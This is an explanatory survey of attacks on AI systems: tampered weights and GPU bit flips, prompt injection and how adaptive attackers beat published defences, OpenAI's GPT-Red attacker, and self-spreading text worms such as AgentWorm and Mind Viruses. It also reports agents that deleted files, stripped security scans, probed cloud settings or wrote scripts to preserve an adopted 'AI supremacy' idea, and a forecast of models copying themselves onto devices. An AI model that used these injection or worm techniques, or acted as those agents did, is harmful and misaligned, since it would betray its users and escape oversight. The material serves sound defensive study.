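An attacker who can write to a model's storage can fine-tune a copy on their own machine and replace the original with it, without having to poison the original's training data. The new file has the same size and layout, so a safetensors loader accepts it. In 2023 Mithril Security demonstrated this with a model it called PoisonGPT. The company edited an open-weight model to give a false answer about the first man on the moon, left its other answers largely unchanged, and uploaded it to Hugging Face under a name one letter different from the original developer's.

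An attacker can also alter weights without touching the file, after a computer has loaded them into memory. Memory chips store each bit as a small electric charge in a cell, and the cells lie in rows. Reading one row repeatedly makes charge leak from neighbouring rows. If enough leaks before the chip next refreshes them, a bit flips from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0. Researchers have used this attack, called Rowhammer, against ordinary processors for about a decade.

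Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025), in *GPUHammer*, were the first to flip bits by hammering memory rows (accessing them repeatedly) on a separate graphics processor (GPU), the kind of chip that runs most AI models. They targeted NVIDIA's A6000, a workstation GPU that cloud companies also rent out. Its memory has a defence that refreshes the neighbours of heavily used rows, but it can track only 16 rows at a time in each section of memory, so hammering 17 or more overloaded it. They found eight bits they could flip across four sections.

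One bit can be enough because of how computers store weights. A common 16-bit format has one bit for the sign, five for an exponent e and ten for a fraction m, and the value is

±2^(e−15) × (1 + m/1024).

Changing the top bit of the exponent from 0 to 1 adds 16 to e, which multiplies the weight by 2¹⁶, or 65,536. A weight of 0.01 becomes about 655, far larger than the values it is combined with. With one such flip, the accuracy of the image classifier ResNet50 fell from 80.26% to 0.08%, and four other classifiers did about as badly. Flips in the fraction had almost no effect. The attack needed at most eight attempts on average to wreck a model.

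The owner would soon notice this sabotage. Planting a backdoor by flipping bits requires more control over which bits flip, but researchers have done it on other hardware. GPUHammer also works only if the attacker shares the GPU with the victim and error correction is off. Error correction stores extra check bits with the data so that the hardware can repair any single flipped bit in a small block and detect two. It would have stopped GPUHammer, but it uses about 6.5% of the memory and slows AI programs by 3% to 10%, and many systems leave it off by default.

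That defence lasted about a year. Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *GPUThor*, hammered the important rows harder than the decoy rows that distract the tracking defence. On the A6000 they got about 114,000 bit flips per gigabyte, compared with 16 for GPUHammer. At that density, several flips sometimes land in one block. With error correction on, they caused 94 double errors in four sections of memory, roughly one an hour. Each stopped every program on the GPU until someone reset it. They also caused one triple error, which the hardware miscorrected as if it were a single error, without raising an alarm.

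Lin and colleagues used that triple error to corrupt the GPU's page tables, the records of which program may use which part of memory. An ordinary user's program could then take full control of the host computer, from which an attacker could presumably rewrite the weights. Preparation took four days, and the decisive step took less than two minutes. The attack flipped no bits on the newer GPUs they tested, or on those with high-bandwidth memory, the type in the server chips that run the largest models. Stronger error correction would help, as would memory that counts how often a program reads each row.

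### Checking that weights are unchanged

The first defence against replaced files is to compare a download's hash, or fingerprint, with the one the developer published. Nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with the same hash when the hash function is a modern one such as SHA-256. But an intruder who can replace the file on a website can often replace the published hash too.

A digital signature closes that gap. The developer signs the hash with a secret key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. To forge a signature, the intruder would need the secret key, which the developer can keep on a separate device. The user needs an authentic copy of the public key.

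The check is worthless if the program that performs it is compromised. Secure boot addresses this by starting from a key that the manufacturer fixed in the hardware. When the machine starts, the hardware checks the signature of the first program before running it. That program checks the next one, and so on up to the operating system. The chain can extend to the software that loads the weights and to the weights themselves.

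Secure boot protects the machine's owner, but a customer or developer elsewhere cannot see whether it worked. Remote attestation gives them evidence. As the machine starts, a security chip keeps a running record R of each component c:

R_new = H(R_old ‖ H(c)),

where H is the hash function and ‖ means joining two values end to end. Software can add to the record but cannot erase it without restarting the machine, so a malicious program that loads later cannot hide its own entry. The remote party sends a fresh random number, and the chip signs it together with the record. The random number stops an attacker from replaying an old, clean report. The remote party then compares the record with the value expected for approved software and weights.

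These checks cover only the moment of loading. If a bit flips in memory an hour later, the file and the record stay the same, so someone would have to hash the weights in memory again to detect the change. Confidential computing protects data while it is in use by running a program in a part of the machine that even its operator cannot read or alter. A developer can send encrypted weights to a customer's server and release the key only after the server passes attestation. In NVIDIA's version, a whole GPU belongs to one customer's protected environment. Lin and colleagues noted in the GPUHammer paper that this prevents an attacker from placing data next to the victim's, which blocks the GPUHammer attack.

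An attacker with physical access can still defeat hardware attestation. In October 2025, TEE.fail extracted secret keys, including ones that sign Intel's attestations, by tapping the connection between processor and memory. With such a signing key, an attacker can forge a report that a compromised machine is clean.

Even when every step works, a matching hash proves only that the weights have not changed since the developer signed them. If Hu and colleagues had signed their backdoored agent, it would have passed secure boot and attestation on every machine and still run the attacker's script. A signature is therefore only as trustworthy as the place where the developer trains and signs the model is secure.

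*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Nevo and colleagues at the research organisation RAND, defines five levels of that security. Level 1 should stop amateurs, level 2 should stop professional criminals who attack easy targets, and level 3 should stop organised crime groups and insiders. Level 4 should stop routine operations by the leading state agencies, and level 5 should stop the operations those agencies treat as a top priority.

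RAND designed the levels to prevent theft, and they only partly address tampering. Keeping few copies of the weights, restricting access to them and vetting the people with access also make unauthorised changes harder. Limits on how much data can leave a developer's systems help prevent theft because a large model's weights take up so much space, but they don't stop an intruder who only wants to alter the weights. A developer at level 5 could also still train on poisoned web pages, since the person who wrote them never has to enter its network.

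## Manipulating an AI system through what it reads

A model with clean training data and untouched weights can still act for an attacker if it reads the attacker's instructions. Attackers already plant such instructions, a technique called prompt injection. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find a New AI Attack Path*, Ox Security examined 542,207 open-source components between July and October 2026. Among the components it flagged as suspicious, 22% of MCP servers (programs that connect agents to outside tools) and 26% of agent skills contained prompt injection or tool poisoning, which hides instructions in a tool's description. These percentages cover only flagged components, so they don't show how common the attacks are overall.

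### No boundary between instructions and data

A language model receives the developer's standing instructions, the user's request and any web page the agent has opened as one sequence of tokens. Markers show where each part begins, and developers train models to prioritize instructions from the developer and the user over the rest. But the model computes its next token from the whole sequence, and no separate mechanism stops a sentence in the web page from working as an instruction.

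In a direct injection, the user types text meant to override the developer's instructions, while in an indirect injection, an outsider hides such text in a web page or email.

Programmers met a similar problem in the 1990s with SQL, the language of database commands. A carelessly written website builds a command by joining its own text to whatever a visitor types into a form, so if the visitor types a fragment of SQL, the database runs it. Parameterised queries prevent this. The programmer sends the command with a blank in it, and the database works out the command's structure before the visitor's text goes into the blank. The database can then treat that text only as a value, whatever it contains.

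Language models have no equivalent, as David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains in the centre's December 2025 post *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. Developers can train a model to favour some parts of its input, or mark the data more clearly, but the underlying technology still doesn't separate instructions from data. He concludes that prompt injection may never be fully fixed in the way SQL injection was.

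He proposes treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program tricked into using its permissions on behalf of someone who has fewer. Programmers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but he thinks they can only limit what a confused language model can do. His argument is based on how current models work. It isn't a proof, and it doesn't rule out a future design that processes instructions and data separately.

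### Adversarial examples, the older form of the problem

Researchers had spent a decade on a related weakness in image classifiers. Take an image x with the correct label y. An attacker looks for a change δ, with no pixel altered by more than a tiny amount ε, that makes the classifier f give the wrong label:

f(x + δ) ≠ y, with |δ| ≤ ε for every pixel.

The altered image, called an adversarial example, looks unchanged to a person. An attacker who has the weights can find the change δ quickly by calculating which way to nudge each pixel to increase the classifier's error. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) recall in *The Attacker Moves Second* that variants of simple, known attacks regularly broke the many defences published at leading conferences.

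Adversarial training held up better. It chooses the weights θ to solve

min over θ of the average of [ max over |δ| ≤ ε of L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ],

where L measures the error. The inner step finds the most damaging change to each training image, and the outer step adjusts the weights to reduce the error on it. According to Nasr and colleagues, this gives meaningful protection only if the training loop keeps searching for new attacks against the current model, and only against the kinds of attack it searches for. Training on a fixed collection of old attacks fails quickly. Text makes the problem harder because it has no natural ε. An attacker can write anything that fits in an email.

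### Defences that passed fixed tests

Nasr and colleagues, who include researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested 12 published defences. Some target prompt injection and others jailbreaks, in which users get around a developer's limits on what the model will do. The original papers reported attack success rates near zero for most of the defences.

Many of those original tests used a fixed list of known attacks. An adaptive attacker instead changes the attack to suit the defence. The team's automated attackers generated a piece of text, tried it on the defended system, scored the result, and used the best attempts to write the next ones. More than 500 people also attacked some of the defences in an online competition.

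| Kind of defence | How it works | Success rate of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting (Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, RPO) | Marks or repeats the trusted text, or adds a prompt optimised to resist attacks | Above 95% |
| Training on known attacks (Circuit Breakers, StruQ, MetaSecAlign) | Teaches the model to resist a prepared set of attacks | 96% to 100% |
| Filters (Protect AI Detector, PromptGuard, PIGuard, Model Armor) | A separate model flags suspicious text | 71% for PIGuard, above 90% for the others |
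| Secret checks (Data Sentinel, MELON) | A hidden test shows whether the text has hijacked the model | Data Sentinel failed in every case; 76% for MELON, or 95% if the attacker knows its design |

Fixed tests can be misleading. Standard attacks on MetaSecAlign succeeded 2% of the time, but adaptive attacks succeeded 96% of the time. Successful attacks often worked around the idea behind a defence. Prompt Sandwiching, for example, repeats the user's request after the untrusted text to keep the model on its task, and the attacks that beat it presented the harmful step as something the task required. MELON runs the model a second time, asking it only to summarise the material, and raises an alarm if the model still tries to take the same actions. One attack beat MELON by including a note that any system summarising the file should ignore the attacker's instructions.

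Human attackers were better still. On a selected set of scenarios they collectively succeeded every time, while the automated search succeeded in 69%.

These rates do not predict how often an ordinary criminal would succeed, because the team gave its attackers plenty of computing power and, for the filters, the detector's confidence score after each attempt. The team was testing whether each defence could be broken, not how many resources that would take, and it still considers filters useful against unsophisticated attackers. Filters can also stop an agent from doing its work, because they discard the whole document along with the attack. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) describes a test in which an agent protected by PromptGuard completed only 16.19% of its users' real tasks while under attack.

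### GPT-Red and training by self-play

OpenAI has tried to put a strong adaptive attacker inside the training loop. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-Red*, describe a model that OpenAI trained to attack its other models. The method is self-play, in which attacker and defenders learn by competing. It starts from GPT-5.5, at the time the company's best model, and each round has five steps:

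1. The training program picks a task, such as handling email or editing code, a defender to carry it out, and a harmful goal, such as sending out a secret key.
2. GPT-Red rewrites one item that a real outsider could control, for example the body of an email or part of a web page. It can try several versions on the defender and study the responses before it submits one.
3. Automatic checks reject any attack that breaks the rules, and GPT-Red earns nothing for it.
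4. The defender does its task with the submitted attack in place. GPT-Red earns a reward if the harmful goal is met, and the defender earns one for resisting the attack and completing the task.
5. Reinforcement learning adjusts both models.

As the defenders improve, old attacks stop earning rewards and GPT-Red has to find new ones. In early trials with a single defender, the attacker often settled on one narrow kind of attack, so the researchers trained it against many different defenders. The training run used about as much computing power as the reinforcement learning for one of OpenAI's recent commercial models.

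One attack that came out of this training was the fake chain of thought. Many models write out their reasoning before they act. GPT-Red produced a search result that imitated such reasoning and included an invented policy and a command to send out data. The target model treated the text as its own earlier reasoning and ran the command. MIT Technology Review's *Meet GPT-Red* reports that an unconnected team developed a very similar attack around the same time.

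To compare GPT-Red with people, OpenAI used scenarios from a public competition. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) report in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* that the competition's 464 participants made 272,000 attempts to attack 13 models. Some attempts succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. OpenAI later recreated the scenarios with GPT-5.1 as the target. GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of them and human testers in 13%, according to the company's announcement, *GPT‑Red* (2026).

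Part of that lead comes from GPT-Red rehearsing on the target. GPT-5.5, which wasn't specially trained to attack, roughly matched the humans without rehearsal and did much better with it. Wallace and colleagues also caution that people may think of scenarios or kinds of attack that GPT-Red would miss. It has had less training on attacks that use images or unfold over a long conversation.

OpenAI also tried GPT-Red on a working product, an AI agent that ran a vending machine in its office. The agent, built by Andon Labs, talked to customers on Slack, set prices and ordered stock. GPT-Red received a description of the system and a simulation to practise on. It then got the real agent to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for $0.50, and cancel another customer's order. The attack used false metadata to make the message look as if it came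 from a trusted administrator.

### How much safer GPT-5.6 became

OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. The most capable version, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections. But The Decoder's *OpenAI is now using AI to attack its own AI* gives a rate of about 3.8% for "stronger" injections. This is probably the result Wallace and colleagues report as below 4% for indirect attacks in the competition scenarios. They ran that test without the model's usual safeguards, so a real attacker should succeed less often.

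Other tests gave very different numbers. GPT-5.6 resisted all the human-written attacks from the competition, apart from one that the grader had wrongly counted as a success. OpenAI told MIT Technology Review that a selection of GPT-Red's strongest attacks worked more than 90% of the time on GPT-5 and less than 23% of the time on GPT-5.6. GPT-5.6's resistance ranged from just over 50% to 89% on attacks and types of task that the researchers had kept out of training, although grading errors account for some of the failures. A single rate is therefore hard to interpret without a description of the attacks behind it, and an attacker can also try many times. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* adds that OpenAI's percentages count successful attempts in its own test environments and do not give the probability of a breach in real use.

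OpenAI made all these measurements itself, and figures from its rival Anthropic are much less favorable. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes results from a benchmark of indirect injections that gave attackers up to 15 attempts. Attackers succeeded 20.0% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol, 20.8% against its predecessor, GPT-5.5, and 2.0% against Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. Anthropic has an interest in this comparison, but that doesn't readily explain why the two OpenAI models scored almost the same when OpenAI's own tests show a large improvement. GPT-5.6 may have learned to resist GPT-Red's kinds of attack better than prompt injection in general.

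Training a model on more attacks may not make it better at resisting them. Help Net Security reports on a university study in which researchers used two automated attackers, PISmith and RL-Hammer, to collect training material for the same small model. PISmith found 7,132 working attacks and RL-Hammer found 4,282. The researchers retrained the model separately on each collection, then tested both versions with new attacks on 40 tasks chosen as known weak spots. In the worst of the four comparisons, attacks succeeded on 19 tasks against the model trained on the larger collection and on 11 against the other. The larger collection also produced the weaker defence in two of the remaining three comparisons. The researchers suspect that the tools mostly reworded a few tricks, so the larger collection was not necessarily more varied.

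The researchers' own system, PIPETTE, gives the attacker an extra reward for techniques it hasn't used before. It also trains the agent to check whether each action serves the user's request. After this training, standard attacks succeeded less than 0.5% of the time on average, and the agent was no worse at ordinary tasks. Attackers who could rewrite an injection about 250 times still succeeded against up to 10% of the 40 weak spots.

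Training does affect how well a model resists these attacks. Gray Swan, the security company behind the competition, found that which company developed a model predicted its resistance far better than the model's general ability did. Safeguards outside the model can matter even more. VentureBeat reports that attacks on Anthropic's browser agent succeeded 31.5% of the time without safeguards and 0.5% of the time with them.

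### CaMeL and defence by design

Another approach assumes that an injection will sometimes fool the model and arranges the system so that little follows from it. The best-known example is CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google, Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich published in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). Suppose a user asks an agent to email the total of the latest invoice to her accountant:

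1. A planning model sees only her request. It writes a short program that finds the invoice, extracts the total, looks up the accountant's address and sends the email.
2. A second model, with no access to tools, reads the invoice and returns the total.
3. An ordinary program, the interpreter, carries out the plan. It attaches a label to each value recording where the value came from and who may see it.
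4. Before each action, the interpreter checks the labels against written rules. One rule might allow an email only to addresses from the user's request or her contacts.

Text in the invoice cannot add a step to the plan, because the planning model never reads the invoice. If that text causes the second model to return an attacker's address, the label still shows that the address came from the invoice, and the interpreter blocks the email or prompts the user. The interpreter resembles Anderson's reference monitor, the small mechanism that checks every attempt to use a program or file.

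On AgentDojo, a public set of everyday agent tasks, CaMeL completed 77% with provable security, compared with 84% for an undefended system. The gap is probably larger in work where an agent must change its plan according to what it reads, such as carrying out a list of jobs in a colleague's email. CaMeL also uses more computing power.

The proof guarantees that the system obeys its rules, provided the interpreter has no flaws, but it doesn't guarantee that the answer is right. A false total in the invoice would still reach the accountant. Somebody also has to write the rules, and users who get too many requests for approval may start to approve everything. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) recommends replacing the interpreter's restricted form of Python with a simpler, purpose-built language, because Python has features that make programs hard to analyse before they run.

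Simpler designs give up more flexibility. For example, an agent can translate each request into one action from a fixed list and never read the result, so an indirect injection can't reach it. David C recommends a rule, taken from an online discussion between two programmers, that a model processing material from a person should have only that person's permissions. An agent reading email from strangers would then have no access to tools that a stranger shouldn't use.

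### Smaller risk or limited damage

OpenAI relies heavily on training but doesn't expect it to end the problem. Its post about its browser agent, *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), compares prompt injection to scams against people and describes it as "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". The company plans to find new attacks before outsiders do, retrain the model and send the new version to every user. In one demonstration, OpenAI's automated attacker planted an email in a user's inbox. When the user later asked the agent to write an out-of-office reply, the agent instead sent the chief executive a letter of resignation.

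David C accepts that training makes attacks harder, but he wants designers to plan for the worst an attacker could do with the system's tools. He writes that a language model may not suit the job if an organisation can't tolerate the remaining risk.

A rough formula makes the disagreement clearer. The expected loss from an attack is p × D, where p is the probability that the injection works and D is the damage the agent's permissions then allow. Training reduces p, while permissions limit D, including whether an injection can make the agent send copies of it to other agents. Any estimate of p depends on the attackers used in the test, and Nasr and colleagues show how much it can rise against a better attacker. The limit on D holds against any injection as long as the program enforcing it works.

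In the vending machine case, more training might have taught the agent to distrust that particular false metadata, but a price-setting tool that checked the sender's actual Slack account would have rejected the request even if the message had fooled the model. OpenAI gives users some advice of this kind, such as keeping the agent logged out of websites when the task doesn't require an account, and checking what it is about to do before confirming a purchase or an email.

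When harm would be irreversible, the case for limiting permissions is much stronger than the case for relying on the model to resist manipulation. But limits aren't enough for every task, because some useful tasks require an agent to act on what strangers have written. An agent that books hotels has to read the hotels' pages and then pay one of the hotels. A rule can cap the price and require the user's approval, but it can't detect whether a hidden sentence on one page influenced the choice. The user's only protection against that influence is the model's resistance to manipulation.

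## Instructions and programs that spread by themselves through AI systems

A prompt injection usually affects only the agent that reads it. If the injected text also makes the agent send copies to other agents, which then do the same, the text is a worm. It contains no program and doesn't need a software flaw to spread.

AI also changes the older kind of worm, a program that breaks into one machine after another. The Slammer worm used the same exploit everywhere, but a worm with access to an AI model could examine each machine and choose an attack to suit it. The machines it attacked would not need to run any AI. Researchers have built both kinds of worm in test environments.

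### How a text copies itself

The full cycle of a text worm has four steps:

1. **Entry:** an agent reads a message, web page or file that contains the text.
2. **Storage:** the agent saves the text in its memory or in a file of standing instructions.
3. **Re-reading:** the agent starts a new session, loads that file and follows the text as part of its own instructions.
4. **Transmission:** the agent puts the text in a message or document that another agent will read.

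Many agents lose their conversation when a session ends. Unless self-spreading text is stored outside the conversation, it can spread only while the agent is still handling the message that brought it.

The best-known early example is Morris II (2024), named after the Morris worm of 1988. It targeted an email assistant that searches a database of old messages before drafting a reply. Schneier on Security's *LLM Prompt Injection Worm* quotes Ben Nassi, one of the worm's makers, on how it spread. The attacker's email first entered the database. When the assistant later retrieved it to answer a question, the email's text made the model (GPT-4 or Gemini Pro) include private data from other emails in its answer. If the assistant then used that answer in a reply to someone else, the reply entered the recipient's database and the cycle began again. In a second version, the researchers hid the text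 in an image. They did this work in a laboratory, according to Dark Reading's *Zero-Click GenAI Worm Spreads Malware, Poisoning Models*.

Similar weaknesses have since turned up in commercial products. The security company Radware found that a hidden instruction in an email could make ChatGPT store harmful commands in its memory, or use the victim's inbox to send the attack to other people. TechRadar's *This 'ZombieAgent' zero click vulnerability allows for silent account takeover* reports that OpenAI fixed the flaw on 16 December 2025 without explaining how. Måløy found a self-copying attack on Copilot for Word, Microsoft's writing assistant, that spreads through documents instead of emails. Two fixes failed, and Måløy published the attack after 144 days. Documents suit this kind of attack because people keep them, reuse them and send them to colleagues, so the attack can persist without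 being stored in an agent's memory.

### OpenAI's simulated worms

In June 2026 GPT-Red, the attacking model that OpenAI uses in training, produced injections that copied themselves, which OpenAI had rewarded it for doing. CBINEWS's *AI版蠕虫攻击现身* (2026) quotes OpenAI's explanation that the injection had to make the target repeat it where others could read it, as well as achieve the usual harmful goal.

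In the simplest case, a user asked an agent to answer an email from a personal trainer's assistant and book a session. A hidden passage in the email told the agent to reply only in Spanish and to quote the whole message at the end. The agent did both, so its reply carried the hidden passage to the next reader. The other examples did more damage. *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections* (Cross, 2026) describes a false system warning that led an agent to delete a folder of reports and then copy the attack into a file. Another injection made an agent remove a security scan from a program's build script. In a longer attack on the messaging service Slack, a chain of messages drew the agent away from its task until it reposted the injection.

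The email and file attacks worked on research models based on GPT-5.4-mini, and the Slack attack worked on GPT-5.5. OpenAI published the results on 25 September and reported no effects outside simulated tools. Its examples stop after one agent has made a copy, so they show that transmission is possible, but not that a second agent would obey the copy and send it to a third.

OpenAI now includes self-copying among the goals that GPT-Red pursues in training, and expects later models to resist it better. This may well help against the kinds of text GPT-Red produces, but as with prompt injection in general, it is uncertain whether it will help against text that other attackers devise.

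### AgentWorm and the configuration file

*AgentWorm* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a text worm could complete the whole cycle in software that people actually use. The test used OpenClaw, an open-source program for running a personal agent, which has more than 40,000 active installations. An OpenClaw agent can run commands, handle files and talk to people or other agents through more than 50 messaging services. Its personality and working rules are stored in ordinary text files, which the agent can edit. At the start of every session, OpenClaw loads these files into the model's standing instructions without checking who wrote them.

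That makes the files a good place for a worm. A stranger's message has little authority when it arrives, but once the agent copies it into the rules file, the model receives it alongside the owner's instructions. Zhang and colleagues contrast this with Morris II, which never took lasting control of the assistant and stopped spreading once the assistant no longer retrieved the poisoned email.

The team tried three ways of delivering the attack: a link to a web page, an add-on skill from OpenClaw's public marketplace, and a direct message containing the attack text. They combined each with three harmful tasks, which were collecting information about the host computer, wasting its computing power, and fetching new orders from the attacker's address. They tested these on five models, for a total of 45 combinations and 2,250 trials, an average of 50 trials per combination. The attack succeeded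 in 63% of all trials and in 82% of those that used a skill. It also passed from one agent to the next up to five times in a row.

The attack procedure allows repeated attempts, and follow-up messages if the target doesn't comply at first, so the 63% is not the chance that a single message infects an agent. The agents also ran with OpenClaw's default settings on a private network, so the trials provide little evidence about agents whose owners have restricted what they may do. But few owners seem to have done so. OpenClaw's own sandbox blocked the attack completely, but Zhang and colleagues found that none of the public configurations they examined enabled the controls that would break the cycle.

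An adapted version of the worm also infected Hermes Agent, a separately developed program with additional security mechanisms, at rates comparable to those for OpenClaw. Both programs let an agent rewrite instructions that it will later trust. A program outside the model could refuse such changes unless the owner approves them, which would stop the worm at the storage step regardless of the message's content.

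### Ideas that agents pass on

AgentWorm uses commands, whereas *Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) examines text that spreads by persuading an agent to adopt a belief or goal and then recruit others. The researchers, from Anthropic, its fellowship programme and the Swiss university EPFL, had a language model produce variants of the persuasive texts, measured how well each one spread, and used the best as the starting point for the next round.

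The researchers first tested a team of six coding agents working on a shared project. One agent began with the mind virus in its standing instructions and could only message the others. After 30 turns, another model read each agent's memory file and scored it from 0 to 3. Only a 3, which meant the file clearly advocated the idea, counted as an infection. The researchers tried two mostly benign ideas, whale welfare and AI welfare, and two harmful ones, the supremacy of one country and the supremacy of AI.

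The benign ideas spread much more easily. One group of agents running Claude Haiku 4.5 became so focused on whales that it started planning software to translate their calls. The idea of AI supremacy spread among agents running DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen 3.5 32B and Gemini 3 Flash, but not among those running Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5.4. Gemini agents that adopted the idea often discussed converting or "purging" the others, and some wrote scripts to preserve it. More serious steps were rare. In one of 20 trials, an agent probed the settings of the cloud machine it was running on.

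Infection rates dropped sharply for all the ideas when the original agent could reach only one other agent, which then had to persuade the rest. The researchers therefore built a second setting, called the virus chain, to study larger networks. In it, two agents meet, exchange messages and then lose their conversation, keeping only their files. If the second agent is infected, it goes on to meet a new one. To keep spreading, the text has to survive both the loss of memory and repeated retelling.

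The ideas changed considerably as the agents retold them. After several meetings, a text about American dominance had become a harmless note about the type of computer the agents ran on. The agents passed on the new version just as readily as the original. Texts that included a request to copy them exactly lasted longer.

The team also used the chain to spread actions such as advertising a cryptocurrency, secretly altering a programming tool, deleting a user's files, or installing software from an unknown source. It found texts that spread each of these four actions on both Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. The text that led agents to delete files presented the deletion as tidying up after a previous user. So the finding that harmful content spreads less well applies mainly to openly harmful content. An attempt to spread the theft of secrets failed on Claude Haiku 4.5 but had some success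 on Gemini 3 Flash.

Resistance varied widely between models, and general ability didn't explain the differences. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was immune in the chain as well. When the researchers put the text directly into its instructions, it deleted the text and warned the other agent. Gemini 3.1 Pro also resisted strongly. But GPT-5.4, which had been immune to the AI supremacy text in the coding team, was about as susceptible to the action texts as the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. A model's resistance to one self-copying text therefore doesn't reliably predict its resistance to another.

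Where an agent stored the text also affected how often it spread. In the chain, 88% of infected agents put it in the file that loads at the start of each session, and these infected the next agent 55% of the time. The other 12% stored it elsewhere and infected the next agent only 17% of the time, mostly because they never mentioned the text again. Agents with a task were also less likely to spread the text, since they tended to get distracted by their work.

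The most effective defence was a short paragraph in an agent's instructions warning it about self-spreading patterns of thought. No agent with the warning became infected, even when the researchers evolved new texts to overcome it. The warned agent often persuaded the infected one to clean its own files.

This result is surprisingly good for a measure that takes so little effort, and it contrasts with the experiments of Nasr and colleagues, in which adaptive attackers almost always got past prompt-based defences against injection. One reason may be that a warned model can recognise a text that has to explain how to copy itself. The attacks may also have been weaker. Papadopoulos and colleagues used a fairly simple search and no advanced jailbreaking methods, so the warning has not yet been tested against the strongest available attacks.

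The researchers then tried the attack on a local imitation of Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, with tens of thousands of them at its peak. The same search found no text that spread successfully. Agents trusted posts less than direct messages, unrelated posts diluted the text, and reposts were too weak to infect other agents. The team got moderate spread on Gemini 3 Flash only by adding ordinary malware, an installation script that overwrote the agent's instruction file. On the real Moltbook, they found several attempts at mind viruses but no evidence that any had spread very well. They conclude that the risk is real but currently limited.

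### Worms that use AI to choose their attacks

A conventional worm is limited to the exploits its author put in it. Even Nimda, which had five ways of spreading, could not infect a machine that blocked all five. A worm that can consult an AI model can inspect a machine, work out which known flaws it probably has, and try another attack when one fails. Against such a worm, running varied software would protect a network less than Geer and colleagues expected, because they assumed that an exploit for one system fails on another.

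Researchers at the University of Toronto presented a prototype of this kind in June 2026. It ran its model on computing power taken from the machines it had infected. It used only known flaws, so patching would still stop it where people install the patches. They tested it on a closed network, which lacks much of what would slow a worm on the internet, including defenders who notice it and disconnect machines.

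A worm that sends prompts to a company's AI service depends on an account that the company can close. One that carries its own model doesn't need an account, but it has to find machines able to run the model and copy a file that may be many gigabytes to each victim, which is slow and fairly easy to notice.

444's *Az Anthropic szerint hónapokra lehetünk attól, hogy az AI önállóan terjedjen* (2026), a Hungarian news article, describes a report in which Anthropic's security testers had an AI agent try to break into internet-connected devices. They also looked at whether a model could copy itself to such devices and run on their built-in chips. They concluded that this would probably work only with smaller models, and that homes and small businesses would be at risk first, through equipment such as security cameras, smart televisions and robot mowers. According to the report, some models may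 be "months away" from this ability.

That is a forecast, and it depends on small models becoming good enough at breaking into devices while still fitting on cheap chips. If it comes true, removing the worm would be difficult, partly because few owners would think to check an appliance such as an oven. The report notes that such a worm has no central point where anyone could switch it off, and advises preparing for a world in which people can no longer get rid of it.

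### When an outbreak grows and when it dies out

The mathematics of epidemics applies to both kinds of worm. Let c be the number of contacts that an infected agent or machine has while it remains infected, and p the chance that one contact passes the infection on. The average number of new infections from each infected host is

R = c × p.

If R is above 1, each generation of infections is larger than the last until the worm runs short of new victims. If R is below 1, the outbreak shrinks. Papadopoulos and colleagues express the same condition differently, saying that a mind virus tends to spread when agents meet more than 1/p others. Combining their two infection rates (55% for 88% of infected agents and 17% for the rest) gives a p of about 0.5, so under the conditions of their chain, an infected agent would need to meet more than two others for the virus to spread.

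Now suppose that a share f of all hosts has complete protection. Only the remaining contacts can cause infections, so the outbreak dies out when

R(1 − f) < 1, which is the same as f > 1 − 1/R.

For example, if each agent meets six others and p = 0.5, then R = 3, and more than two thirds of the agents need protection to stop an outbreak. With 60% protected, each infection still causes an average of 3 × 0.4 = 1.2 new ones and the outbreak grows, but with 70% protected the average falls to 0.9 and the outbreak dies out. The unprotected 30% also benefit, as unvaccinated people do when most of those around them are immune.

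Partial protection is much less useful than these numbers suggest. If a defence blocks only a share e of infections, the condition becomes R(1 − ef) < 1. With R = 3 and a filter that stops 60% of infections, the left side is 1.2 even if every agent has the filter. Defenders would then have to improve the filter or reduce the number of contacts. Cross suggests requiring human approval before an agent sends messages in bulk, which reduces c and works however persuasive the text is.

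An outbreak can be large even when each infection causes fewer than one new infection on average (R below 1). Each starting infection leads to an average of 1/(1 − R) infections, counting itself, or ten when R = 0.9. At that rate, an attacker who infects 10,000 agents directly by email would end up with about 100,000 infected agents.

The simple formula also assumes that hosts have similar numbers of contacts and mix at random. Agent networks don't look like that. One agent may answer a single person's email while another posts in a channel that hundreds of agents read. Well-connected agents are more likely to catch an infection and also pass it to more others. If links are random but each agent has its own number of contacts k, a better formula is

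R = p × (average of k² ÷ average of k − 1).

The −1 excludes the contact that passed on the infection. Suppose one agent in a thousand has 200 contacts and every other agent has two, with p = 0.1. The average is about 2.2 contacts, so the simple formula gives R = 0.22 and predicts that outbreaks will die out quickly. The better formula gives R = 1.9. Protecting only the busiest 0.1% of agents would bring R down to 0.1 or less, so it makes sense to first protect the agents that post to shared channels.

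Protection is also correlated between agents, because those that run the same model share its resistance and its weaknesses. If 80% of agents run a model that resists a particular text, f is 0.8 and an outbreak with R = 3 will fail. If the attacker finds wording that works on that model, all of those agents lose their protection at once and f drops to zero. A company also tends to use one model throughout, and its agents communicate mostly with each other, so a worm could spread through that company even when f for the whole network is above the threshold.

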